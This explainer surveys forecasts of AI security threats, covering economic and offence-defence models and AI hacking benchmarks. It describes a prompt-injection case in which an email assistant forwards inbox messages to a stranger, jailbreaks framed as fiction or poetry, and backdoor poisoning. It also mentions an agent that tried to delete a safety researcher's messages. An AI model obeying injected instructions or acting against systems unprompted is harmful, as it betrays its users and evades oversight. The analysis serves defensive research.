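# Forecasting which threats will dominate AI security

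## What AI security covers and what it means for a threat to dominate

AI security is the part of computer security that covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that people carry out with AI and, increasingly, harm that AI systems do to other systems without being told to. Governments, companies and researchers publish forecasts of which of these threats will matter most over the next few years. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about facts, and partly because they draw the borders of "AI security" in different places and mean different things by "dominate".

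### Three classes of threat

An attack on AI targets an AI system's model, data or instructions, or the tools and accounts the system can use. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example in which a stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions. The recipient's AI email assistant processes the message, follows the hidden instructions and forwards sensitive messages from the inbox to the stranger.

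In an attack with AI, people use AI as a tool, and the target doesn't have to involve AI. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) cites a case in which researchers got a chatbot to write a fraudulent email by presenting it as a scene from a novel. In the scene, a persuasive character called Bob offers Alice exclusive concert tickets if she emails him her credit card details.

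The third class is attacks by AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. An attack by an agent is a harmful action it takes against a system that no person asked for. Rescorla mentions a mild case, in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who works on AI safety. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from authors at the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and elsewhere, calls for research on a much worse case, in which an agent attacks the computers it runs on.

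Real incidents can fall into more than one of these classes. To get the concert-ticket email, the researchers first had to get past the chatbot's safeguards, which is an attack on AI, and the email they obtained was material for an attack with AI. The email assistant that forwards private messages does the harm itself, but the case stays in the first class because a person asked for it. Two analysts could get different totals from the same incidents, depending on how they handle such cases. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which classifies attacks on agents, assigns each attack exactly one primary class according to the mechanism that decided the outcome, and a compound incident may be split into several attacks. The categories in *Agentic AI Security* (2025) overlap on purpose.

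Sources disagree on whether the third class belongs to AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI security as an AI system's resilience to intentional attacks by adversaries, which excludes attacks with AI and damage that an agent does on its own. Rescorla describes a common convention with a similar effect. It treats misbehaviour as a "security" problem if an attacker provokes it and a "safety" problem if no malicious party is involved, though he calls the line blurry. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adopts a broader international standard, which defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain unauthorized access to it or use of it. This wording does not require the attacker to be human.

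Official usage has not settled either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides its draft guidelines into securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. It has no separate category for agents that act unprompted. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project page for the guidelines (the "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), still listed the draft as under review in November 2026. Gekker and colleagues use a broad definition that covers all three classes, including the containment of potentially malicious agents. The broad definition is more useful for comparing forecasts because the narrow one excludes two of the three candidates from the start.

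### The basic terms

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, mostly keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and, according to Rescorla, have historically trailed the closed models by about six months to a year.

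In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data to influence the model, whose weights are shaped by that data. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to give it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Developers of large language models train on text from nearly the whole internet, which gives an attacker many places to plant material.

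An agent is a model with a program around it. In Rescorla's description, the program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model only produces text, but when that text names a tool in a special format, the program runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. An agent that books a meeting goes through the loop twice, once to look up when people are free and once to send the invitation.

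Prompt injection exploits this arrangement with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model reads, such as a web page or the email in the first example. The attack works because the system doesn't clearly separate instructions it should trust from outside data it should only process. The Frontier Model Forum points out that prompt injection is older than agents. Agents raised the stakes because an attacker who controls one can alter files and send messages, rather than just produce bad text.

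In computer security, a system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to enter or influence it. Every tool a developer adds to an AI agent enlarges the agent's attack surface. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers begin to use before a fix exists. Zero-days feature heavily in forecasts about attacks that use AI, because current models are good at finding software flaws.

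### How the field's focus has moved

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the study of attacks on machine learning back to spam filters in 2004 and image classifiers about ten years later. To attack an image classifier, an attacker computes whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel of a photograph would increase the classifier's error, then shifts the pixels that way, typically by no more than 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers could state this problem exactly, since the change had a size limit and a wrong label was an unambiguous success, but according to Rando and colleagues it remains largely unsolved.

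Gekker and colleagues write in their opening chapter that this early work assumed a model was a narrow component of a larger system, with a bounded job such as recognising images or spotting fraud. They say this began to change with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and changed faster from 2023. Models that could write about anything led to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards so that it produces harmful content. One example that Rescorla cites rewrites the forbidden request as a poem. The field lost much of its earlier precision, because "harmful" has no formal definition, attackers can type anything, and people were still better than automated search at devising the worst inputs when Rando and colleagues examined the question in 2025.

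As models grew more valuable, their weights became worth stealing. Gekker and colleagues write that the weights now embody billions of dollars of research and are priority targets for foreign intelligence services. RAND has a five-level security scale for this threat. A thief with the weights can also train the refusals out of the model, which Rescorla calls relatively straightforward with today's open-weight models. Distillation is a slower route, in which a competitor queries a model many times and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million such exchanges to the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI.

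AI security has most recently turned to attacks on agents. *Agents of Chaos* lists eight classes, including prompt injection, corruption of an agent's stored memory, attacks through its tools and add-on skills, and attacks that exploit several agents working together. *Beyond Predictable Paths* reports an extensive literature on the security of AI and agents but relatively few documented operational incidents.

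Each time, researchers moved to the systems that companies were deploying and left the older problem unsolved. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that extrapolate from the literature. Someone extrapolating in 2015 would have ranked doctored images near the top and could hardly have included prompt injection, because the systems it targets did not exist yet.

### Four meanings of "dominate"

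A threat can dominate by causing the most incidents, the largest actual losses, or the largest expected loss once rare disasters count, or by drawing the most attention and money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that threat A causes 1,000 incidents a year at $50,000 each, threat B causes 10 a year at $10 million each, and threat C has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster. A causes the most incidents, B causes the largest losses in any year without C's disaster ($100 million, against $50 million for A), and C has the largest expected loss, at $200 million a year.

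| Invented threat | Incidents in most years | Loss in most years | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | $50 million | $50 million |
| B | 10 | $100 million | $100 million |
| C | 0 | $0 | $200 million |

Threat A causes the most incidents, and threat B causes the largest loss in 99 years out of 100. Threat C has the largest expected loss, at $200 million a year, because it has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss.

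C's position in the ranking is less secure than A's or B's because it depends on the estimated yearly chance of a disaster. If the true chance is 0.5% rather than 1%, C only ties with B, and at 0.25% it ties with A. Experience will not soon show which figure is right. The probability of ten years without the disaster is about 90% (0.99 to the tenth power) if the yearly chance is 1%, and about 95% if it is 0.5%. Either way, after a decade the record will most likely show no disaster for C, compared with 10,000 incidents for A and a billion dollars of losses for B. Anyone who ranks threats by expected loss therefore relies on scenarios and expert judgement for the entries that decide the ranking, while rankings based on incident records will tend to leave C out.

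British figures show how far incident counts and losses diverge, though they cover all cyber attacks, whether or not they involve AI. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, says the incident team at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026. Of these, 337 needed the team's support and 80 were nationally significant, so a ranking by number of incidents depends on which reports it counts. Government research puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from its 2025 attack, roughly 1.3% of that annual figure. The NCSC thinks the attack also contributed to the UK's growth of only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025, which would make the full damage larger, so a ranking by losses has to specify whose losses it includes.

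*Agentic AI Security* reports that prompt injection was the most widely discussed attack in the literature on agents, but this reflects what researchers study more directly than what criminals do. Spending is slightly better evidence of how serious a threat is, because it commits money, but budgets also depend on what can be bought. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* lists recent British commitments: £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots, £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. A severe threat may have a cheap remedy, or none that money can yet buy, so the first two sums don't show that officials consider ordinary vulnerabilities nearly twice as dangerous as runaway agents. Gekker and colleagues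 had experts score importance separately from cost-effectiveness largely for this reason.

### What forecasts draw on, and how to check them

Forecasts of these threats draw on three trends. One is capability, which covers what models can do for an attacker or a defender and how well they withstand manipulation. Researchers can measure capability in tests, so there is a lot of data, but a test result doesn't show whether anybody will use the ability.

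The scale of deployment is a separate factor. Even a flawless method for hijacking email agents can't harm anyone in an office that doesn't use them. Rescorla argues that people would keep deploying new AI systems even if the models stopped improving today, in which case the attack surface would grow while capability stayed the same.

Another factor is the behaviour of attackers, which changes more slowly than the technology. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In the latest year the report covers, most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and the deception of staff. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing. Attacks by AI agents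 are harder to forecast this way, because there is no attacker whose habits one could study. Forecasters can instead study how often agents overstep their instructions and how much access people have given them.

People can check a forecast later only if it has a date, a defined event and a probability. "Prompt injection will be the top threat of 2027" has a date but no probability, and the event is undefined because the forecaster has not chosen among the four meanings of "top". The NCSC's headline forecast is much better. As Constantin reports, the agency considers it highly likely that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware will have hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. In an earlier assessment, which runs to 2027, the NCSC explains that its verbal terms correspond to set ranges of likelihood on a government yardstick, so "highly likely" is more precise than it looks.

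The forecast is weak because it defines the event loosely. "AI-powered" could mean malware that queries a model while it runs, or malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, which is a far easier condition to meet. "By 2028" could mean the start of that year or the end. A companion forecast is even looser. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the NCSC expects attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology "at scale" by 2028, but the forecast gives no number for what counts as "at scale".

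A strict version of the ransomware forecast could give an 85% probability that, by 31 December 2028, the NCSC will publicly confirm a ransomware attack that interrupted service at a British hospital, airport or power station and in which the malware called an AI model while running. The wording and the number are invented for illustration. Victims and agencies keep many attacks quiet, so this version is partly a forecast about disclosure and could fail even if the attack took place. One failure would not discredit the forecaster, because events with a probability of 85% should fail to happen about 15% of the time. Judging the forecaster requires many such forecasts, so that the share that came true can be compared with the probabilities stated in advance.

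## Theory: attackers' incentives and the balance between attack and defence

Most recorded attacks still use familiar methods, so a forecaster who expects something new must explain why attackers would change. Forecasters usually base that explanation on one of two theories. An economic theory predicts which attacks will be profitable for criminals. The other theory, from military studies, predicts whether attackers or defenders gain more when both get better tools.

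### IBM's market-share forecast

The economic argument assumes that criminals invest as businesses do. A new kind of attack is expensive to develop and cheap to repeat, so it is profitable only when many targets share a weakness. Organisations tend to share a weakness when they use the same technology. Criminals will therefore leave a new technology alone until enough organisations use the same version of it.

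In IBM's 2024 threat index, its X-Force research team forecast that criminals would start attacking generative AI at scale once a single technology held 50% of the market, or once the market had consolidated around three or fewer technologies. X-Force had not yet seen any campaign engineered with AI, although it had found more than 800,000 posts mentioning "AI" or "GPT" in criminal forums and markets in 2023.

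X-Force supported the threshold with three precedents. In its account, the dominance of Windows Server led to malware for shop tills and to ransomware that relied on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network. Fraud through business email grew rapidly as Microsoft 365 approached half of its market, and malware that mines cryptocurrency followed the consolidation of cloud providers. These cases are weak evidence for a threshold of one half, because attacks followed in all three. A fair test would also include dominant technologies that criminals ignored and minor ones they attacked.

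Criminals seem to attack minor products as well as dominant ones. Mosk (2026) tracked software flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. By October 2026, attackers had exploited 2.39% of the flaws in products from 13 large American firms, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. For thousands of other vendors, from Samsung and Dell to developers of website plugins, the share was 1.49%. A large market makes a flaw more attractive, but not so much that attackers wait for a product to become dominant.

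### What makes an attack profitable

The threshold follows from the attacker's profit, which is N(sv − c) − F, where N is the number of targets, s the share of attempts that succeed, v the payoff from a success, c the cost of each attempt and F the cost of developing the attack. In an invented example, 1% of attempts succeed, a success pays $5,000 and each attempt costs $10. Each attempt then brings in $50 on average, which leaves $40 towards the development cost.

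| Case | Margin per target | Development cost | Attack pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $40 | $200,000 | 5,000 targets |
| AI cuts the development cost | $40 | $20,000 | 500 targets |
| AI errors spoil a tenth of the successes (s = 0.9%) | $35 | $200,000 | about 5,700 targets |
| Defenders halve the success rate (s = 0.5%) | $15 | $200,000 | about 13,300 targets |
| Defenders cut it to a fifth (s = 0.2%) | $0 | $200,000 | never |

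In a market of 10,000 firms, 5,000 targets is a 50% share, which matches IBM's threshold. If AI cuts the development cost to $20,000, the break-even share drops to 5%. It also drops to 5% if the market grows to 100,000 firms, even if the development cost stays the same. No fixed share can be the right trigger, because criminals need a certain number of victims, and the share that represents depends on the size of the market and the cost of the attack.

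A vendor's market share doesn't measure N very well either. Prompt injection exploits a confusion between instructions and data that is common across vendors' AI systems, so a single attack may work against several of them. But two customers of the same vendor may connect their agents to different tools, so an attack that empties one firm's mailbox may do nothing at the other.

Even a profitable attack has to earn criminals more than their other options. If they could earn $100,000 from ordinary phishing in the time the new attack takes, they would need 7,500 targets at the original development cost and 3,000 at the lower one. If AI also doubled their phishing income to $200,000, they would need 5,500 targets instead of 3,000. So AI could make attacks on AI platforms much cheaper to develop without making criminals much more willing to switch to them.

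This seems close to what IBM's X-Force has observed. The *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has not changed attackers' methods but has greatly increased their speed, scale and efficiency. X-Force also recorded a 44% rise in attacks that began by exploiting a public-facing application, which IBM attributes largely to missing authentication controls and AI-enabled discovery of flaws. IBM sells security services, and its announcement doesn't separate the two causes.

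AI can also lower the cost of each attempt, which matters most when the victims are small. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and 1% of attempts succeed, with each success bringing in $500. The attacker earns $5 per attempt on average, so the attack loses money however many targets there are. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) puts the cost of a complete run of a research prototype at about $0.70 in model fees. At $0.70 per target, an attack that cost $20,000 to develop would become profitable after roughly 4,650 targets. A real criminal would have other expenses, but lower costs can still make it profitable to attack small organisations that weren't worth attacking before.

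Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same formula in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. They expect language models to make little-used software worth attacking and to let criminals tailor an attack to each victim, which raises v.

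To test the idea of tailoring, Carlini and colleagues ran language models over half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. Without human help, a model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the cheapest models cost roughly $60 to $100, so using a model would be more profitable only if the additional information was worth more than the difference. Carlini and colleagues argue that the attack will eventually be profitable because models keep getting cheaper.

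This argument holds even if models are unreliable. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. The table shows a similarly modest effect on the break-even point. A defender who relies on the same model can't tolerate its errors as easily.

### The forecast since 2024

Breaking even under the formula takes thousands of reachable targets, and AI chatbots have far more users than that. Current Analysis' *IBM X-Force Threat Index 2026* (2026) reports that IBM found 300,000 chatbot credentials for sale on the dark web. That is sixty times the break-even number in the starting example, and it counts only leaked logins. Most chatbot accounts are probably worth far less than $5,000 to a thief, though. The payoff depends on what the AI system can access. Derek Manky, who leads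 threat intelligence at the security vendor Fortinet, argues that an agent with access to email, documents and business applications is a valuable target even if its software has no conventional flaw, because an attacker who hijacks it inherits its permissions.

Deployment in firms is therefore the premise to watch, particularly the number of agents with access to money or confidential data. Security worries have slowed deployment somewhat, and according to IBM they are the reason more than one in four AI initiatives have been cancelled, been postponed or failed to scale. A count of firms that use AI in some form would overstate N, because many of their systems can't do anything an attacker would pay for.

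IBM's later reporting describes no wave of attacks on AI platforms like the one it forecast. In a 2026 IBM article, an X-Force analyst still wrote only that the platforms "may become direct targets", and called AI-assisted theft of ordinary credentials the larger risk. The chatbot credentials are weak evidence of attacks on the platforms themselves. They appear to be the ones that IBM describes as no longer valid and as matching malware infections and leaks from 2024 or earlier, so thieves probably took them along with everything else on infected computers. However, IBM also reports that more than one in three organisations believe cyberattacks have already compromised their AI capabilities. This figure is self-reported, and "compromised" may include anything from a leaked password to a hijacked agent.

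The forecast can't be judged right or wrong because IBM's summary doesn't specify whether market share means users, revenue or something else, or how many attacks would count as "at scale". The absence of a wave of attacks fits the forecast if the market is still fragmented, but contradicts it if three companies already control the market. The reasoning about returns has held up better than the 50% figure, since criminals have so far used AI mainly to do profitable things faster.

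On this reasoning, attacks that use AI should spread before attacks on AI, and they should move towards smaller victims. Murphy and Stone (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, arguing that badly defended companies have escaped so far because skilled attackers are scarce and police can sometimes identify the culprits. AI reduces the need for skill and may erase the habits and reused tools by which investigators recognise a group.

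The model doesn't cover attackers who aren't after money. WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that investigators attributed to North Korea, caused more than $4 billion in losses, while victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, according to Murphy and Stone. A ranking of threats by criminal profit would have put it near the bottom. For the same reason, the model doesn't cover the theft of AI model weights by a state or an attack by an AI agent that nobody instructed.

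### Finite flaws and the advantage of searching first

The other theory concerns the offence–defence balance. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) notes that the term can refer to relative spending, the extent of damage or the difficulty of attacking. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) define it by how much an attacker can expect to achieve given what each side invests, and then ask what happens when both sides invest more.

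In a simple model of software security, a program has a fixed number of flaws, V, of which attackers find A and defenders find and fix D. If the two sides search independently, attackers end up with an average of A × (1 − D/V) zero-days, meaning flaws they found and defenders missed. In a program with 100 flaws, attackers average 9 zero-days when each side finds 10 flaws, 25 when each finds 50, and 9 again when each finds 90. If defenders find all 100, attackers have none. When both sides find the same number of flaws, increasing that number helps attackers until it reaches half the total, and helps defenders after that.

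Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as equivalent to more investment, so their model applies directly to AI. The optimistic case for defenders follows from the model. A given program has a finite number of flaws, and the company that wrote it can search for them before release, when attackers can't yet reach it. Once the company fixes a flaw, knowing about it no longer helps an attacker. With good enough tools, the company could find nearly all the flaws before attackers do. One early example is a flaw in the SQLite database engine that Google discovered with AI and, as Murphy and Stone recount, helped to fix before release.

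The model also assumes that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that the two sides search independently. Relaxing the last assumption helps defenders, because both sides may find the same flaws if they use similar AI tools. In the extreme case, where both sides find the same 50 flaws, attackers are left with none instead of 25. Researchers could settle more of the dispute by measuring how far the discoveries of different AI models overlap than by developing further theory.

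Mosk offers good evidence on what happens when defenders get better tools first. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave 13 large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. Attackers did not have it, and neither did the Chinese firms that serve as the main comparison group. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

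That drop is less encouraging than it sounds, because the exploited share halves automatically if a firm publishes twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number. Mosk finds that the number of exploited flaws did not change. The steady count does ease the worry that a flood of disclosures would give attackers more material, but it doesn't show that attackers have started to run out of flaws. Conditions also strongly favoured defenders, since D rose sharply while A stayed roughly the same. Once attackers have comparable models, A will rise too, and by the formula so will their haul, unless defenders fix still more. For example, if defenders have fixed 60 of 100 flaws, attackers who go from finding 10 to finding 60 increase their haul from 4 to 24.

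### New code and late patches

The most direct objection to the finite-flaws argument is that companies keep changing their programs. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a pool of hidden flaws, which new code adds to and discovery removes from, and a backlog of known flaws that a limited repair team works through. The backlog stays under control only if, over the long run, genuine flaws are discovered more slowly than the team can fix them.

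In an example with invented numbers, a company has 1,000 hidden flaws, finds 1% of them a month, adds 10 new ones a month and can repair 20. It repairs all 10 that it finds each month, so the number of hidden flaws stays at 1,000. If AI then makes discovery ten times faster, the company at first finds 100 flaws a month but can still repair only 20, so a backlog builds up. Eventually the number of hidden flaws falls to about 100 and discoveries fall back to 10 a month. Clearing the backlog takes about seven and a half years, or about 13 months if the company also triples its repair capacity to 60 a month.

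If a company's new code adds 30 flaws a month and it can repair only 20, its backlog grows by 10 a month. AI-written code could cause this if the company ships much more code without a matching fall in flaws per line. Lohn expects AI to produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend", though he also thinks it may help engineers design safer ones.

Faghani also simulated a network of 260 connected systems, with discovery up to ten times faster. Faghani claims in the abstract that, in networks built around a few hubs, separating systems from one another can limit the spread of an attack better than faster repair. In the paper's results for such a network, however, the risk score was lower with doubled repair capacity (0.66) than with separation (0.83). Faghani did not fit the model to data from real companies, so the repair condition deserves more weight than these scores.

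Evidence on repair is mixed. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) describes human developers as struggling to keep pace with automated discovery. Mosk found no slowdown at the firms with Mythos, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But this finding covers only flaws that the firms had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that pace, publishing the first month's finds would take roughly 21 months.

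When repair is the bottleneck, it helps to know which flaws attackers will use. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should run attacking agents against their own systems to find out. This could spare them many repairs, since attackers exploited only about one in forty of the flaws that Mosk counted at the 13 firms.

A vendor's patch also does nothing until customers install it. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used. It patched most of its systems but missed an application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in that May and took records on about 148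 million people.

For an organisation like this, D is the number of flaws it has closed on its own machines, regardless of how many its vendors have found. If attackers know 90 of 100 flaws and the organisation has closed 10, 81 are still usable against it. A published patch can temporarily increase the risk, because attackers can study it to learn what it fixes. Murphy and Stone expect AI to speed this up. Mosk's encouraging results come from 13 of the world's best-resourced software makers and don't measure whether their customers installed the patches.

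In two mathematical models, harm can increase even when attack and defence stay in balance. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that if AI speeds up both sides fourfold, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, but successful attacks become more frequent because everything happens faster. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) shows why average patching times can mislead. Suppose the number of attackers using a flaw doubles every month while defenders close half of the remaining openings. Each month then brings as many attacks as the one before, and the total grows without limit. The total stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. Attackers' interest can't grow forever, but the few systems that stay unpatched longest may account for much of the damage.

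The same gap could open between countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies Murphy and Stone's argument to states whose defenders can't get the best models because of price, infrastructure or another country's export decisions, while their adversaries can. Some of the benefit does spread to other vendors. Mosk found that after the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

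For ordinary software, the theory suggests that attacks on known flaws at organisations that patch slowly will be a greater threat than zero-days against the largest vendors. It can't be used to predict when defenders will gain the advantage. It also doesn't cover phishing, because Garfinkel and Dafoe left social engineering for future work, and there is no finite list of ways to deceive an employee.

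### Attack surfaces that defenders cannot exhaust

The finite-flaws argument applies poorly to attacks on AI systems, because an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in practically unlimited ways. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis of missile defence fits better. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, so if the attacker doubles its missiles and the ship doubles its interceptors, about twice as many missiles get through. Similarly, a filter that stops 99% of prompt injections lets through 10 of 1,000 attempts and 100 of 10,000, and AI makes extra attempts easy to make.

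Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when testing and repair would be enough to defend an AI system. If the number of possible attack inputs is finite, defenders eventually close all of them, provided that every open attack always has some chance of being discovered, that repairs work and that later updates don't undo them. The guarantee weakens when the attack surface grows, as it does each time a company gives its agents a new tool. Defenders may then eventually close each attack without ever having all of them closed at the same time.

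However, defenders can deter criminals who want a profit without complete protection. Majumdar and Chavan also model a defender who chooses a budget first and an attacker who then decides how hard to search, and they derive the smallest budget that makes the attacker give up. In the earlier profit example, cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.2% made the attack unprofitable at any scale, but the same cut would hardly discourage a spy agency that wants one particular company's mail.

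Automated defence also gives attackers new openings. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that defensive agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. It also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in the fixes they offer to overworked software maintainers. Such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated checks catch only around 62% of cases. A company that accepts AI-reviewed patches to speed up its repairs could therefore introduce new flaws.

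Both theories are relevant to how much damage an AI agent could do if it attacked without instructions, but they don't predict how often that will happen, since both assume an attacker who has already decided to attack. Such an agent can use the same unpatched flaws as a criminal, and it doesn't need to profit from the attack.

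## Tests of how well AI models can hack

Both theories depend on numbers from outside the theory, mainly what an attack costs and how many flaws attackers can find. Researchers get some of these numbers by testing AI models on hacking tasks in closed environments. A forecaster can then estimate when criminals could have a certain ability by extending the trend in scores by a year or two and adding the time criminals need to get comparable models. To estimate the number of attacks, the forecaster also has to make assumptions about who will use the ability and how well their targets are defended.

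Public statements tend to leave out these assumptions. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* describes an April 2026 open letter in which the British minister Liz Kendall told business leaders that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months. She urged them to plan for rapid growth in those capabilities over the next year and warned that criminals would target companies of every size. The figure came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had measured the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete in a laboratory.

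### Puzzles, simulated networks and real software

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag puzzle. Testers hide a short text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Success is unambiguous, and testers can run many puzzles cheaply. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks, which require one to three years in the field, rose from under 10% to about half in two years, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

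A puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps on several machines. Testers study the whole sequence on a cyber range, a simulated network. The security company Irregular notes in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks understate the risk. Its observation seems to suggest that they overstate it, because a tester who misses these failures will think the model more capable than it is.

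Testers can also have models search real software for flaws that nobody planted. This comes closest to what an attacker wants to do, but testers have less control over the difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to difficulty for models.

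A model's training data may also include published flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorization could explain the gap, though the newer flaws may be harder. The 39% is more relevant to a forecast about zero-days.

### The cyber time horizon

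AISI combines a model's results on many single tasks into a time horizon, the task length at which it estimates the model would succeed 80% of the time. Its researchers measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and they estimate the horizon from the model's success rates on short and long tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then fit an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each date to estimate how long the horizon takes to double. The scenario *AI 2027* uses a similar measure, which it calls a "hacking horizon".

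In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. It repeated the calculation leaving out one model at a time, and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the earlier rate and about 34-fold at the revised one.

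| Doubling time | Growth in two years | A 16-minute horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (estimate of November 2025) | 8 times | about 2 hours |
| 5.0 months (slowest with one model left out) | 28 times | about 7 hours |
| 4.7 months (estimate of February 2026) | 34 times | about 9 hours |
| 4.1 months (fastest with one model left out) | 58 times | about 15 hours |

Two new models soon exceeded both trends. The suite contains six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. These results came less than a year after Sonnet 4.5's release, whereas going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years on the 4.7-month trend. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, since Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time.

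The same results show that the tests were becoming too easy to measure the newest models. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests can't distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon. AISI could calculate horizons for the new models only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for the calculation to work. AISI wrote that it couldn't tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

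The human times are also a weak point. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. METR, a non-profit, measures time horizons on its own software engineering tasks. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, so the fast growth is probably not limited to one set of tasks.

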